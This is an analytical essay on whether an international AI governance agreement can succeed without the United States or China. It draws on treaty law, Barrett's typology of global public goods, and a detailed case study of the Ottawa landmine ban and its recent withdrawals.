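# AI agreements without the United States or China: what past regimes that lacked a great power show

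## The question: can an AI agreement work if a great power stays out?

States manage many shared problems through international regimes. A regime is a set of rules on one subject, usually a treaty, and the bodies that run it. Membership is voluntary, and great powers, the few states with military and economic influence in every region of the world, have often declined to join. Some regimes have operated for decades while a great power stayed out. Others have collapsed or faded, and historians and diplomats have put much of the blame on the absent state.

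Governments that want international rules on artificial intelligence now face the same problem. Companies in the United States and China build the most advanced systems, and the US government opposes any global body to regulate them. Other governments have to decide whether to write rules anyway.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (UK Treaty Series text, 1980) contains most of the law of treaties. It allows an international conference to adopt a treaty's text by a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. A great power that dislikes a draft therefore cannot always stop its adoption. The Rome conference of 1998, for example, adopted the statute of the International Criminal Court although the United States and China voted against it. Outside such conferences, the default is that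 every state that took part in the drafting must agree to the text.

The next step is signature, but most large treaties also require ratification. For these, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, a signature expresses willingness to continue the process and does not establish consent to be bound. The signatory's one duty in the meantime is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and that duty lapses once the state makes clear that it will not become a party. The United States signed the International Criminal Court's statute in 2000 and ended this duty in 2002 by notifying the United Nations that it did not intend to join.

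A state ratifies a treaty to establish internationally its consent to be bound. Domestic law determines who must approve first. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must vote in favour, and presidents have signed many treaties that the country never joined. A state can also join later by acceding to a treaty that others have already negotiated and signed. Accession has the same legal effect as ratification, according to WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property.

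A treaty enters into force on the terms written into it. If it has none, every negotiating state must consent first, which would give each of them a veto. Drafters normally avoid this by requiring a set number of ratifications, such as 40 for the landmine treaty and 60 for the criminal court. Once in force, the treaty binds its parties, meaning the states that have consented to it and for which it is in force. A non-party is a state that never joined or has since left.

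Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-party without its consent, and the state must accept any obligation expressly and in writing. This holds however many other states ratify the treaty. A treaty rule can still bind outsiders if it has also become customary international law, a practice that states generally follow because they regard it as law. For example, the United States accepts much of the Vienna Convention as custom, although it has never ratified it. But custom usually forms slowly, and a state that objects persistently while a custom is forming can generally stay outside it.

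A country can leave the landmine treaty by giving six months' notice and the Paris Agreement on climate change by giving a year's. If a treaty has no exit clause, a country may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, it stays in force for the remaining parties even if withdrawals leave it with fewer members than it needed to take effect.

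Here, "refusal" means either staying out of a treaty or leaving it. Some treaties allow reservations, which let a state join but exempt itself from a particular provision. The landmine treaty, the court's statute and both climate treaties discussed below forbid reservations, so a government that objected to one clause had to accept it or refuse the whole treaty.

None of this applies to summit declarations, which do not legally bind even the governments that sign them. Most existing AI rules are not legally binding either. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) cites the UN scientific panel on AI's count of more than 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide. The panel found that AI governance is largely voluntary and happens mostly inside companies.

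### Five regimes with a great power missing

The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, signed in Ottawa in December 1997, bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of landmines designed to be set off by a person. The United States, Russia and China have never joined. The convention still operates, with more than 150 parties, although five states bordering Russia left it in 2025 and 2026.

The International Criminal Court opened in The Hague in 2002 to try individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. It later gained jurisdiction over aggression. China never signed the court's statute, and the United States and Russia signed but then announced that they would not ratify it. About 120 states belong to the court, which still investigates and holds trials.

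The League of Nations began work in January 1920. Its members promised to act together against any state that broke the League's rules by going to war. The US Senate refused to approve membership, the Soviet Union stayed out until 1934, and Japan and Germany gave notice of withdrawal in 1933. The League dissolved itself in 1946, and the United Nations took its place.

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997 to set binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. The United States signed it but never ratified it. China ratified it but, as a developing country, had no emission limit. The protocol entered into force in 2005 and remains in force, but its last emission targets expired at the end of 2020.

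The Paris Agreement of 2015, its successor in practice, lets each party choose its own target. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined three months later and left again in January 2026. The agreement still operates, and China has been a party throughout.

Supporters of going ahead without a great power usually cite the landmine ban, the International Criminal Court and the Paris Agreement, while sceptics cite the League of Nations and the Kyoto Protocol. But the great powers were absent in different ways. The United States never joined the League, has left the Paris Agreement twice, and helped negotiate the Kyoto Protocol but refused to ratify it. China joined the Kyoto Protocol but had no obligation under it to cut emissions.

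### What an AI agreement would have to govern

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write software, analyse documents and plan experiments, unlike one that only recognises faces or plays chess. Frontier AI is an awkward subject for a treaty because the most capable systems keep changing. Even a single government has trouble defining it in law. A US executive order of June 2026 leaves the designation of "covered frontier models" to a classified process, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

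The pace of AI progress is also a difficulty. Tanner and colleagues also report the UN panel's finding that AI agents' capacity to complete software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. Agents are systems that carry out multi-step work on their own. The landmine treaty, a fast one, took fifteen months from signature to entry into force, long enough for two to four doublings. Kyoto took more than seven years, long enough for at least a dozen at the same rate.

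Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems. Training a frontier system involves repeatedly adjusting an enormous quantity of internal numbers until the system performs well, which takes many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Serving the finished system to users takes additional chips. Few countries have that many. The UN panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%.

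Everyone else shares the remaining tenth. The middle powers, states that have influence but lack a great power's resources, have the most at stake in this question. In AI, the term refers to the advanced economies other than the United States and China, such as Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Canada. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that none of them can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep meaningful technological choice.

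The two leading states disagree about global rules. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026, President Donald Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that would "control and stifle" the technology, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). China supports global governance of AI if it is based at the United Nations. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the American position to a belief that international bodies hold back innovation and are open to Chinese influence. It attributes the Chinese position to a wish to weaken American leadership and gain influence abroad.

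### Two answers

One answer is that willing states should agree on a standard and put it into practice, and those who refused will adapt to it later. Chatham House, a London research institute, makes a cautious version of this case. It recommends that small coalitions of governments, researchers and AI companies set common standards for tasks such as detecting deepfakes or watermarking AI-generated content, which other countries could then adopt. It also takes up a suggestion from Costa Rica that countries build a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027: shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reporting, and tests that work in many languages. Companies would have their own reason to go along, because a developer could demonstrate compliance once instead of paying for a separate certificate in each country.

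Chatham House concedes that such work cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China. The stronger version of this answer also requires a reason why states that refused would change their minds. One possible reason is commercial. A company based in a country that refuses the rules may still want customers in countries that accept them, and its interests can differ from its government's. CSIS notes that Microsoft and Meta both took part in the September 2025 launch of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, while the US government stayed away.

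Another argument for going ahead without the United States is that its position may change. CSIS lists international steps that the country backed between 2019 and 2024, including the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and a UN General Assembly resolution on AI that it led. The American position reversed in 2025, and a later administration could reverse it again. The United States could then join a working regime whose rules its members had already tested. If other countries waited instead, on this view, they would have to start from nothing each time American politics became favourable.

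The opposing answer is that an AI agreement without the states that build frontier AI governs nothing that matters. This argument starts from the legal rule that a treaty binds only those who accept it. If the companies that train the most capable systems work under American or Chinese law, and neither state is a party, the treaty does not govern how those systems are trained, however many other governments sign. CSIS makes the milder claim that meaningful global governance is difficult "without the participation of the leading technology holder". It concludes that the American rejection greatly reduced the UN dialogue's relevance in the near term, but still counts the breadth of participation as an achievement.

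People who take the harder line can add that going ahead could hurt the members. Strict rules may hold back their own developers, who are already behind, and send customers and investment to the two countries outside. The outsiders are also setting their own standards. The US government wants other countries to adopt American AI systems, standards and governance models, so a coalition that spends years on a common rulebook may find that its members already use technology built to another country's standards. If this is right, the talks that matter are those between the United States and China. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in September 2026 to open a line of communication on AI safety. In November, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve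 humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

Supporters and sceptics often have different agreements in mind. Supporters are often thinking of common definitions and incident reports, which are useful to the countries that adopt them regardless of who else does, and which do not require any company to stop training a model. Sceptics are usually thinking of an agreement that would limit what the leading developers build, or make them prove it is safe before they release it.

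## What makes a state pivotal

A state is pivotal in law if a treaty cannot enter into force without its ratification. The treaty's drafters decide which states, if any, are pivotal in this way. For example, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has still not entered into force, lists 44 states that must all ratify it. Austria and Peru are on the list, although neither has ever had nuclear weapons, and either could have blocked the treaty as surely as the United States.

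Other treaties don't name states but require ratification by countries that account for a set share of the regulated activity. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, needed ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of those chemicals. Under such a rule, any country or group of countries with more than a third of consumption can veto the treaty by staying out. A state can also gain a veto when another state refuses to ratify. The Kyoto Protocol had a similar rule, and Russia's ratification became essential once the United States had refused to ratify, as the economist Scott Barrett explains in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006).

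A state is pivotal in effect if a regime cannot achieve its purpose without that state's cooperation, whatever other states do. The political scientist Robert Keohane argues in *After Hegemony* (1984) that governments cooperate when they adjust their policies in ways that further their partners' goals. They can do this without bargaining, so a state that follows a treaty's rules without joining it is also cooperating.

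A state's size and power don't determine whether it is pivotal. By the late 1970s smallpox survived only in the Horn of Africa, so eradicating it worldwide depended on some of the poorest countries. A great power can also damage a regime without being pivotal, because its refusal to join can discourage other states from joining. Barrett notes that Australia stayed out of Kyoto after the United States did, and that Canada, whose largest trading partner is the United States, hesitated before it ratified. If the discouraged states could have met the target and chose not to, the great power was influential but not pivotal.

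### Survival and effectiveness

People who disagree about whether a regime "worked" are often measuring different things. A regime survives if its members keep meeting, its staff get paid and its rules stay in force. It is effective if it changes what it was set up to change, compared with what would have happened without it. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger draw a similar distinction in *Integrating theories of international regimes* when they ask what makes some regimes more effective, or more robust, than others.

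A regime can be in force without achieving much. Writing in 2006, Barrett counted the Kyoto Protocol's entry into force as a success of a kind, but predicted that without the United States the treaty would not materially reduce the concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. The international commission that manages Atlantic tuna had about 35 members when Barrett wrote, and it had begun to restrict trade with countries that ignored its catch limits, but this had little effect. Outsiders stood to gain more by catching the fish as the commission protected them better. A regime can also be effective and then close, as the smallpox campaign did.

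A treaty that requires large sacrifices gives states a reason to stay out, so governments sometimes have to weaken it to gain members. Barrett argues that this happened at Kyoto. A pivotal state can therefore damage a regime from inside as well as from outside, if it will sign only a treaty that requires very little.

### Five kinds of public good

Whether a state is pivotal in effect depends mostly on how states' contributions combine. Economists study this question through public goods, which people can enjoy without using them up or paying for them. Whiteside (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, gives the classic example of a lighthouse, which warns every ship, including those whose owners paid nothing. Each shipowner would rather let someone else pay, which economists call free riding, so too few lighthouses get built.

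A national government can solve this problem with taxes, but there is no world government to do the same for global public goods. Barrett defines these as goods that, once provided, "no country can be prevented from enjoying," as quoted in a survey of the term by EPAR (2016), a policy research group at the University of Washington. States have to supply them voluntarily, and Barrett sorts the goods in *Why Cooperate?* by what their supply depends on. The table below condenses the full scheme, as reproduced by AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI.

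| Type of good | What supply depends on | Examples | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The largest effort by one state or one group | Asteroid defence, scientific knowledge | Not usually |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort by any state | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials | Yes, unless states only need to coordinate |
| Aggregate effort | All efforts added together | Limiting climate change, protecting the ozone layer | Yes |
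| Mutual restraint | States refraining from something | Non-use of nuclear weapons, bans on nuclear tests | Yes |
| Coordination | States doing the same thing | Standards for oil tankers and cars | No, once enough states take part |

For a **single best effort**, an absent state is pivotal only if nobody else can supply the good. In a 2006 chapter, Barrett considers a good that states either supply or do not. If the country that benefits most would gain more than the good costs, it is better off paying for everything itself, and the others benefit for free. The polio vaccines fit this case because American researchers developed them for Americans, and doctors then used them around the world. If no single country's benefit exceeds the cost but their combined benefit does, the good is still worth having, but several countries have to share the cost.

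If the first country stays out, the others still have reason to go ahead as long as the remaining benefits, B2 and below, add up to more than C and they have the skills and the money. European states went ahead without the United States when they founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, under a 1953 treaty.

A **weakest-link** good is the opposite case. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* illustrates it with Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 example of an island where each landowner builds a stretch of dyke. The lowest stretch determines how well the whole island is protected, so raising the others achieves nothing. Any non-party that can leave a gap is therefore pivotal, however small it is. Antibiotic resistance is similar, because resistant bacteria that develop in one country can spread to all the others.

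A pivotal state may still be willing to cooperate. Eradicating smallpox cost about $100 million more than controlling it would have, and Barrett puts the benefits at about $1.35 billion a year, mostly from lives saved in poor countries and vaccinations no longer needed in rich ones. Once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one had a strong reason to finish. The main obstacle was that some poor countries could not afford the work, and foreign aid covered about a third of the cost. A weakest-link regime fails when a state that could close the gap gains from leaving it open, or when a state lacks the means to close it and gets no help.

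A **coordination** good depends on enough states adopting a standard to make it worthwhile for the rest. Tanker owners used to wash oil from their tanks into the sea, and early treaties failed to limit how much they released. In the 1970s a treaty instead required separate tanks for ballast water, which inspectors could easily check, and ports could turn away ships that lacked them. As more ports did so, a tanker without the new tanks lost more of its value. By 2003 the treaty's members had almost 97% of the world's shipping tonnage. A state is pivotal to such a standard only if the others cannot reach the tipping point without it.

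**Mutual restraint** has no single test for which states are pivotal, because the term describes what states contribute, not how their contributions combine. If one breach can ruin the good for everybody, as the release of a dangerous pathogen might, restraint is a weakest-link problem. If each breach adds a little more harm, as each nuclear test in the atmosphere adds fallout, the outcome depends on the total. No state is pivotal if each state's compliance brings its own benefit. For example, a country that stops laying mines in its own fields makes them safer whether or not other countries do the same.

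### The test for a total, and leakage

Having many participants helps most when the outcome depends on aggregate effort, the sum of all states' contributions. In this case, state p is pivotal in effect if the other states would fall short of the target T even if each contributed as much as it could. The target must also be reachable with p's participation, because otherwise every state would count as pivotal to an impossible goal.

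Whether a state is pivotal depends on the target. If the other states together can cut at most 40 units of pollution, a state is pivotal to a cut of 50 but not to a cut of 30. Two states can also be pivotal together when neither is pivotal alone. Suppose A and B can each cut 40 units, everyone else can cut 20 in total, and the target is 50. If only one of them refuses, the rest can still cut 60, but if both refuse, the rest can cut only 20.

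People will argue about what counts as "the most it could possibly contribute." A government that wants to blame an absent power has reason to understate what it could have done itself. Physical limits are fairly easy to establish, but political ones are not, and a test based on what voters would accept would make almost any large state pivotal.

Outsiders also often change their behavior in response to a treaty, which the simple sum does not account for. When a treaty raises costs for industries in member countries, some production moves to countries without the restriction. This is an example of leakage, which occurs when a restriction inside a regime increases the restricted activity outside it.

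Suppose the world produces 100 units of a pollutant each year, 60 by the members of a treaty and 40 by a single state outside it. The members cut their output by half, or 30 units. Some of their customers then buy from the outside state instead, and its output rises by 12 units, which offsets 40% of the cut. The world total falls by 18 units, to 82.

At the same 40% leakage rate, the members would have to cut 50 of their 60 units to reduce world pollution by 30. Even if they stopped polluting altogether, world pollution would fall by only 36, and any larger reduction would require the non-party's cooperation. Without leakage, the members could have achieved a reduction of 60 on their own, so leakage makes the non-party pivotal to every target between 36 and 60. If the rate rose above 100%, the treaty would increase world pollution. The 40% rate is an illustration, and real rates depend on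 how easily production can move and how much of the trade the members can control.

For the same reason, a great power can achieve only so much alone. Barrett reproduces a 1988 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that the world would lose half its ozone layer by 2100 without controls, 1.2% with the Montreal Protocol, and 49% if the United States alone carried out the protocol. The benefits to the United States of acting alone would still have been 65 times the cost, partly because the damage would have come later.

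### How a treaty can change the answer

The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because its drafters made staying out less attractive. Members could not trade the restricted chemicals, or products containing them, with non-parties. A country that stayed out still benefited from a healthier ozone layer, but it lost access to the members' markets. Once enough countries had joined, that loss exceeded what it saved by not complying. From 1990, the treaty also covered developing countries' extra compliance costs through a fund that had raised $1.6 billion by the time Barrett wrote.

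Barrett's explanation depends on whether a threat is both severe and credible. A threat is severe if the outsider would lose more from it than it gains by staying out, and credible if the countries making it would be better off carrying it out than doing nothing. Leakage can make a threat more credible. If members are losing business to an outsider, restricting trade with it protects their own industries, so the outsider has reason to believe they will do it.

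The tuna commission shows the limits of this method. Its members imposed trade restrictions, so the threat was credible. But a fishing country with a large home market, or with buyers among the many countries outside the commission, could ignore them. The effect of such restrictions depends on how much of the outsider's market the members hold, and a great power usually has a very large home market. Kyoto had no comparable penalty for staying out, and most other industrial countries went ahead after the United States refused to join, so it lost little by refusing.

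### Does cooperation need a dominant state?

The tests above describe what other states could do without a great power, but international relations scholars disagree about what those states will do. According to hegemonic stability theory, the international system is more likely to remain stable when one state, the hegemon, dominates it. The theory builds on the economic historian Charles Kindleberger's argument that a stable world monetary system needs such a power. A hegemon gains so much from an orderly world that it is willing to bear much of the burden of maintaining it, and it can pressure states that do not contribute. Supporters point to British dominance in the nineteenth century and American dominance after 1945, and to the disorder between the world wars, when no state filled the role.

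In Barrett's terms, this is the case in which B1 exceeds C. The theory is strongest for goods that one rich state can supply, and weaker for those that depend on states' combined effort or on the weakest link, where even a hegemon needs the others. Relying on one large payer also gives that payer leverage. The United States withheld money from the UN in the 1990s to negotiate a lower contribution, and in 2000 the General Assembly agreed to reduce the US share of the regular budget from 25% to 22%.

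In *After Hegemony*, Keohane accepted that American power had helped to create the main economic regimes of the postwar period, but argued that they could outlast it. He reasoned that regimes are "easier to maintain than to create", so governments that share enough interests will keep a working regime going under conditions in which they could not have built it. He thought new regimes were also possible without a hegemon if the shared interests were important enough, though they would be harder to establish.

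This is encouraging for a regime that a great power leaves, but less so for one it never joins. Keohane was also writing mainly about a United States that had become weaker and less willing to adjust its interests to those of Europe and Japan, but still belonged to the institutions it had founded. A state that leaves and competes with the members is a harder case.

*Equilibrium Trade Regimes* (Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas, 2025) distinguishes more sharply between creating a regime and maintaining one. In its economic model, the leading country chooses whether trade runs on rules or on power, and the leader changes over time. Only a hegemon can move the system from power to rules, which is a more pessimistic view of how regimes are created than Keohane's. Later leaders that are not hegemons may keep the rules because they expect to lose the lead one day and want protection when they do. The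 rules last only if they are not too costly to set up, governments care enough about the future, and the lead changes hands often. The model covers only trade, where a state outside the rules can use its market against the others one at a time.

Domestic politics may matter more than any of this. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that competition and conflict between major powers now depend less on the number of such powers than on their nationalist programmes, strongman leaders, and the small, loyal circles that make their foreign policy. If so, counting the great powers helps to identify which states a regime needs, but does little to predict whether they will join.

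Constructivists, who hold that shared ideas and rules help to shape what states want, question the assumption that a treaty affects only its members. Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* begins with a series of treaties that other states concluded without the United States, and often without China, India and Russia. Theories that treat power as the source of rules have trouble explaining why states would make such treaties. Bower treats international law as a social practice, through which a treaty may influence even governments that reject it. It can do this by creating stigma, which is social disapproval strong enough that even non-parties avoid a practice, hide it or excuse it. The landmine ban is the main evidence.

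If constructivists are right about a particular practice, the test for a pivotal state still holds, but the outsider's likely contribution is no longer zero, because it may follow the rule without signing. Nuclear weapons offer some support, since no government has used one in war since 1945, even against a country that had none. But AI Impacts, drawing on Barrett, attributes the taboo partly to a common understanding of how destructive a nuclear war would be. Fear of retaliation also discourages use, which makes the separate effect of stigma hard to measure.

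*Cooperating without America* (Brem and Stiles, 2008) tests the rival theories on six agreements that other countries reached despite American opposition: the Kyoto Protocol, the International Criminal Court, the landmine ban, the ban on child soldiers, the UN programme on small arms, and the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms. Contributors examined how well realism, which stresses power, liberalism, which stresses interests and institutions, and constructivism predicted the course and result of each negotiation. The cases show that American opposition does not always prevent an agreement, but they cannot show how often such attempts fail, because the other states went ahead in all six.

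The six agreements differ in how much they need the United States. Kyoto's purpose depended on total worldwide greenhouse gas emissions. The Cartagena Protocol lets an importing country assess a genetically modified seed before allowing anyone to plant it, so each member protects its own farmland even though the United States, a major exporter, never joined. Controls on small arms depend more on what other countries do, because a buyer refused by one government can look for a supplier in a country with looser rules.

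## The landmine ban: a norm that spread to non-parties

The landmine ban is the best-known case of a regime that seemed to change the behaviour of states that refused to join it. By 2015 few governments inside or outside the treaty still used anti-personnel mines. That restraint has weakened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and five members have left the treaty.

### Why Canada left the consensus forum

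Anti-personnel mines explode when anyone, soldier or farmer, steps on them or comes close, and they can remain live for decades after a war. In the mid-1990s governments tried to restrict them through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members make new rules only by consensus. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that the states that used mines most would not accept a ban. The talks therefore produced only modest limits. The consensus rule still lets a few states block agreement in this forum. In November 2026 US and Russian opposition kept members from agreeing on a mandate for a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

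Canada started a separate negotiation, now known as the Ottawa process, which some people propose to copy for AI. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa, and at the end he invited governments to return fourteen months later to sign a finished treaty. Canada treated campaign groups as partners, assembled small and middle powers that already agreed on the goal, and kept the talks out of UN bodies where one objector could stop them. Governments had to endorse a total ban before they could take a full part in the final round, so those that wanted only limits could watch but not slow the talks.

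The United States first took full part in the talks in that final round, in Oslo in September 1997. President Bill Clinton had been an early supporter of a ban, but his negotiators wanted changes to the draft. They asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, where mines were part of South Korea's defences against the North. They wanted to keep the anti-personnel mines that American aircraft scattered among anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from clearing them. They also wanted to delay the ban's full application by several years and make it easier for a country to withdraw if its supreme interests were at stake.

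The request about mixed systems was based on a fair argument. The draft allowed the anti-tank mines that other armies used, which had built-in devices that explode when someone tampers with them. American negotiators said their scattered anti-personnel mines served the same purpose. But the conference refused the exemptions. If it had made an exception for Korea, it would have struggled to deny one to any other country with a dangerous border. Campaigners also wanted governments to regard the weapon as unacceptable everywhere, and a treaty that permitted it in one place would have undercut that aim. The United States withdrew its proposals on 17 September, and the conference adopted the text the next day.

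The Oslo conference kept the mine ban's text strict, and the United States did not join. At Kyoto three months later, by Barrett's account, governments weakened a climate treaty to gain members. The mine ban could stay strict without the United States because each country that complies gets most of the benefit itself, so the ban doesn't depend on any single state.

In December 1997 in Ottawa, 122 countries signed the treaty, which took effect in March 1999. Its parties also promise never to acquire the mines, and the ban applies "under any circumstances". A new party has four years to destroy its stockpile and ten to clear its minefields, although the other parties can extend the clearance deadline.

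### Obligation inside, pressure outside

In *Norms Without the Great Powers*, Bower describes two ways such a treaty can work. The first is obligation among members. The landmine ban has no court or sanctions, but its members report on their progress every year and meet to discuss it. A government that misses a deadline has to explain itself to the others in the treaty's own terms.

By late 2025, 94 members had destroyed a total of more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025). Global Rift reports that 32 members have cleared every minefield they knew of. Others are far behind. Greece was due to destroy its stocks by 2008 and Ukraine by 2010, but both still have some. Of the 32 members with land left to clear in 2025, 26 had been clearing it for at least twenty years.

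Bower's second mechanism relies on older laws of war that states outside the treaty already accept. One of these requires armies to distinguish between civilians and combatants, and another forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The treaty's preamble gives both principles as grounds for the ban. A critic of the United States can therefore argue, without claiming that the treaty binds it, that a weapon which explodes under anyone who steps on it is hard to reconcile with a rule the country has accepted for generations.

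The accused government then has to reply. It may say that its mines switch themselves off after a few days, that it marks its minefields, or that Korea is a special case. Each reply defends a narrower use of mines and partly concedes that ordinary mines are a problem. If enough governments argue like this, the stigma grows. The process depends on the accused government caring about the accusation.

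### What had changed by 2015, and since

According to Bower, 15 states used anti-personnel mines in 1998, but by 2015 the number had fallen to about two a year. About 50 states had once produced the mines, and only 12 still had the capacity in 2015. None of the 34 former exporters was still making confirmed transfers. The later figures in the table come from the Monitor's 2025 report and from ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), which covers the Monitor's 2026 edition.

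| Activity | Before the ban | Bower, 2015 | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| States using mines | 15 in 1998 | About two a year | Five: Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia and Ukraine |
| States producing mines | About 50 | 12 with the capacity | 12 listed in 2025, four of them apparently active |
| States exporting mines | 34 | No confirmed transfers | Two US transfers to Ukraine in late 2024 |

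The number of governments using landmines fell sharply between 1998 and 2015, including among those outside the treaty. But these figures don't measure how many mines were laid. One government fighting a long war can lay more mines than a dozen governments fighting small ones, so the rise from two users to five understates the scale of mine use in Ukraine. The number of users also depends on how many wars are under way in a given year, so 1998 alone may be a poor baseline.

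Timing makes it harder to say what caused the decline. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, four years before Axworthy's invitation, so the treaty cannot explain that decision. Opinion was already turning against the weapon, and that shift may have produced both the treaty and some of the restraint that people credit to it. At most, the figures suggest that the treaty gave an existing trend a clear rule, and governments and campaigners to defend it.

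### The United States as a non-party

American conduct is the best test of the stigma, because the United States had mines, fought several wars after 1997 and had openly refused the treaty. Its forces scattered mines in the Gulf War of 1991. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) records one isolated use of anti-personnel mines since then, in Afghanistan in 2002, although other accounts often say there was none. The country also made no new anti-personnel mines, gave none to other governments until 2024, and paid for more mine clearance than anyone else.

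Official U.S. policy changed far more often than practice did. In June 2014, at a treaty conference in Mozambique, the Obama administration said that the United States would no longer produce or acquire anti-personnel mines. It also said it was "diligently" looking for a way to join the treaty eventually, Just Security reported. It later ruled out using the mines outside Korea. In 2020 the first Trump administration reversed this and let commanders use worldwide "non-persistent" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. President Biden restored the earlier limits in 2022.

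For about two years, American commanders had permission to use these mines and apparently did not. An expert quoted by CBS News in 2026 put the last American use of anti-personnel mines in 2002. Bower's theory predicts such restraint, but military convenience would also explain it. Mines mostly help an army hold ground. American forces usually controlled the air and were advancing or patrolling, so mines would have got in the way of their own troops.

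In November and December 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine for use in the war, under what it called a "limited exception" to its policy. Officials stressed that the mines would soon become inert and that Ukraine had agreed not to lay them in populated areas. The United States would have had little need to give these assurances if it had considered the weapon normal, so some stigma remained. That stigma affected how the United States explained the transfer, and perhaps which mines it sent, but it did not stop the transfer, even though Ukraine was a party to the treaty and had promised never to acquire such mines.

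The second Trump administration has offered fewer justifications for keeping landmines. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo that ended Biden's policy and called the reversal a "force multiplier", according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. He gave officials 90 days to recommend a new policy. According to the Department of War (2025) text, this policy should contain no geographic limits and should leave decisions about use to combatant commanders, the officers who run American operations in each region. Abramson notes that the permission covers only non-persistent mines, which the treaty also bans. Even this administration has therefore kept the distinction between persistent and non-persistent mines that earlier ones used to defend American mines.

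A few months later, the United States apparently used landmines for the first time in more than two decades. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a report that photographs showed American anti-tank mines scattered near Shiraz, in southern Iran. The treaty does not cover anti-tank mines, so the photographs do not establish that the United States has resumed using banned mines. But the Gator system that drops anti-tank mines can also carry anti-personnel mines, and Human Rights Watch asked in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) which types American forces had used.

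### Did the treaty change its members?

Many political scientists distrust treaty records because states tend to join treaties that require little change from them. This selection objection applies well to the landmine ban. If the governments that signed in 1997 were those that had no use for mines, their later compliance is weak evidence of the treaty's effect, because they would have behaved in much the same way without it.

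The states that later left fit this pattern quite well. Finland relied on mines to defend its long border with Russia and stayed out when the treaty opened for signature. It joined only in 2012, when a war with Russia seemed remote. Poland signed in 1997 but did not ratify until 2012. Both countries left after the threat from Russia returned.

Bower replies that some states joined while they were fighting wars, when giving up a weapon should have been hard. Colombia, for example, ratified in 2000 during a long conflict with guerrillas, and Iraq joined in 2007 during an insurgency. These cases are good evidence against the claim that only peaceful countries signed up, but weaker evidence against the more careful claim that the countries that joined gave up little. In many civil wars, the rebels plant most of the mines and the government's soldiers step on them. A government in that position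 loses little by renouncing mines, and membership can help it get foreign money for clearance. The Monitor's 2025 report found that armed groups had used mines in ten member states, including Colombia.

Selection cannot explain restraint among non-parties, since they never joined the treaty. But several non-parties used or supplied mines when they looked useful. India and Pakistan laid them on a large scale along their border during a military standoff in 2001 and 2002. Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine, and Myanmar's army has used them more as its civil war has spread. The United States sent them to an ally under attack. In these cases, governments that feared losing ground or were already losing it turned to mines despite the stigma. The stigma probably had the most influence on governments for which mines had become only slightly useful, and there were many of those between 1999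 and 2022.

### Five withdrawals and a suspension

No state had left the treaty before 2025. In March 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving, and Finland's government followed in April. Withdrawal takes effect six months after a state files notice. Based on the filing dates in Human Rights Watch (2025), the three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Finland, Lithuania and Poland also planned to start producing mines again.

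Ukraine could not withdraw in the same way, because under the treaty a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 it instead announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty until the war ended, which the treaty does not provide for. In Oslo, the United States had asked for an easier exit in an emergency, but the other governments refused because they wanted a rule that would hold during wars, when armies are most tempted to use mines. In its first large test, the rule kept Ukraine formally inside the treaty, but there is growing evidence that Ukrainian forces have laid mines anyway.

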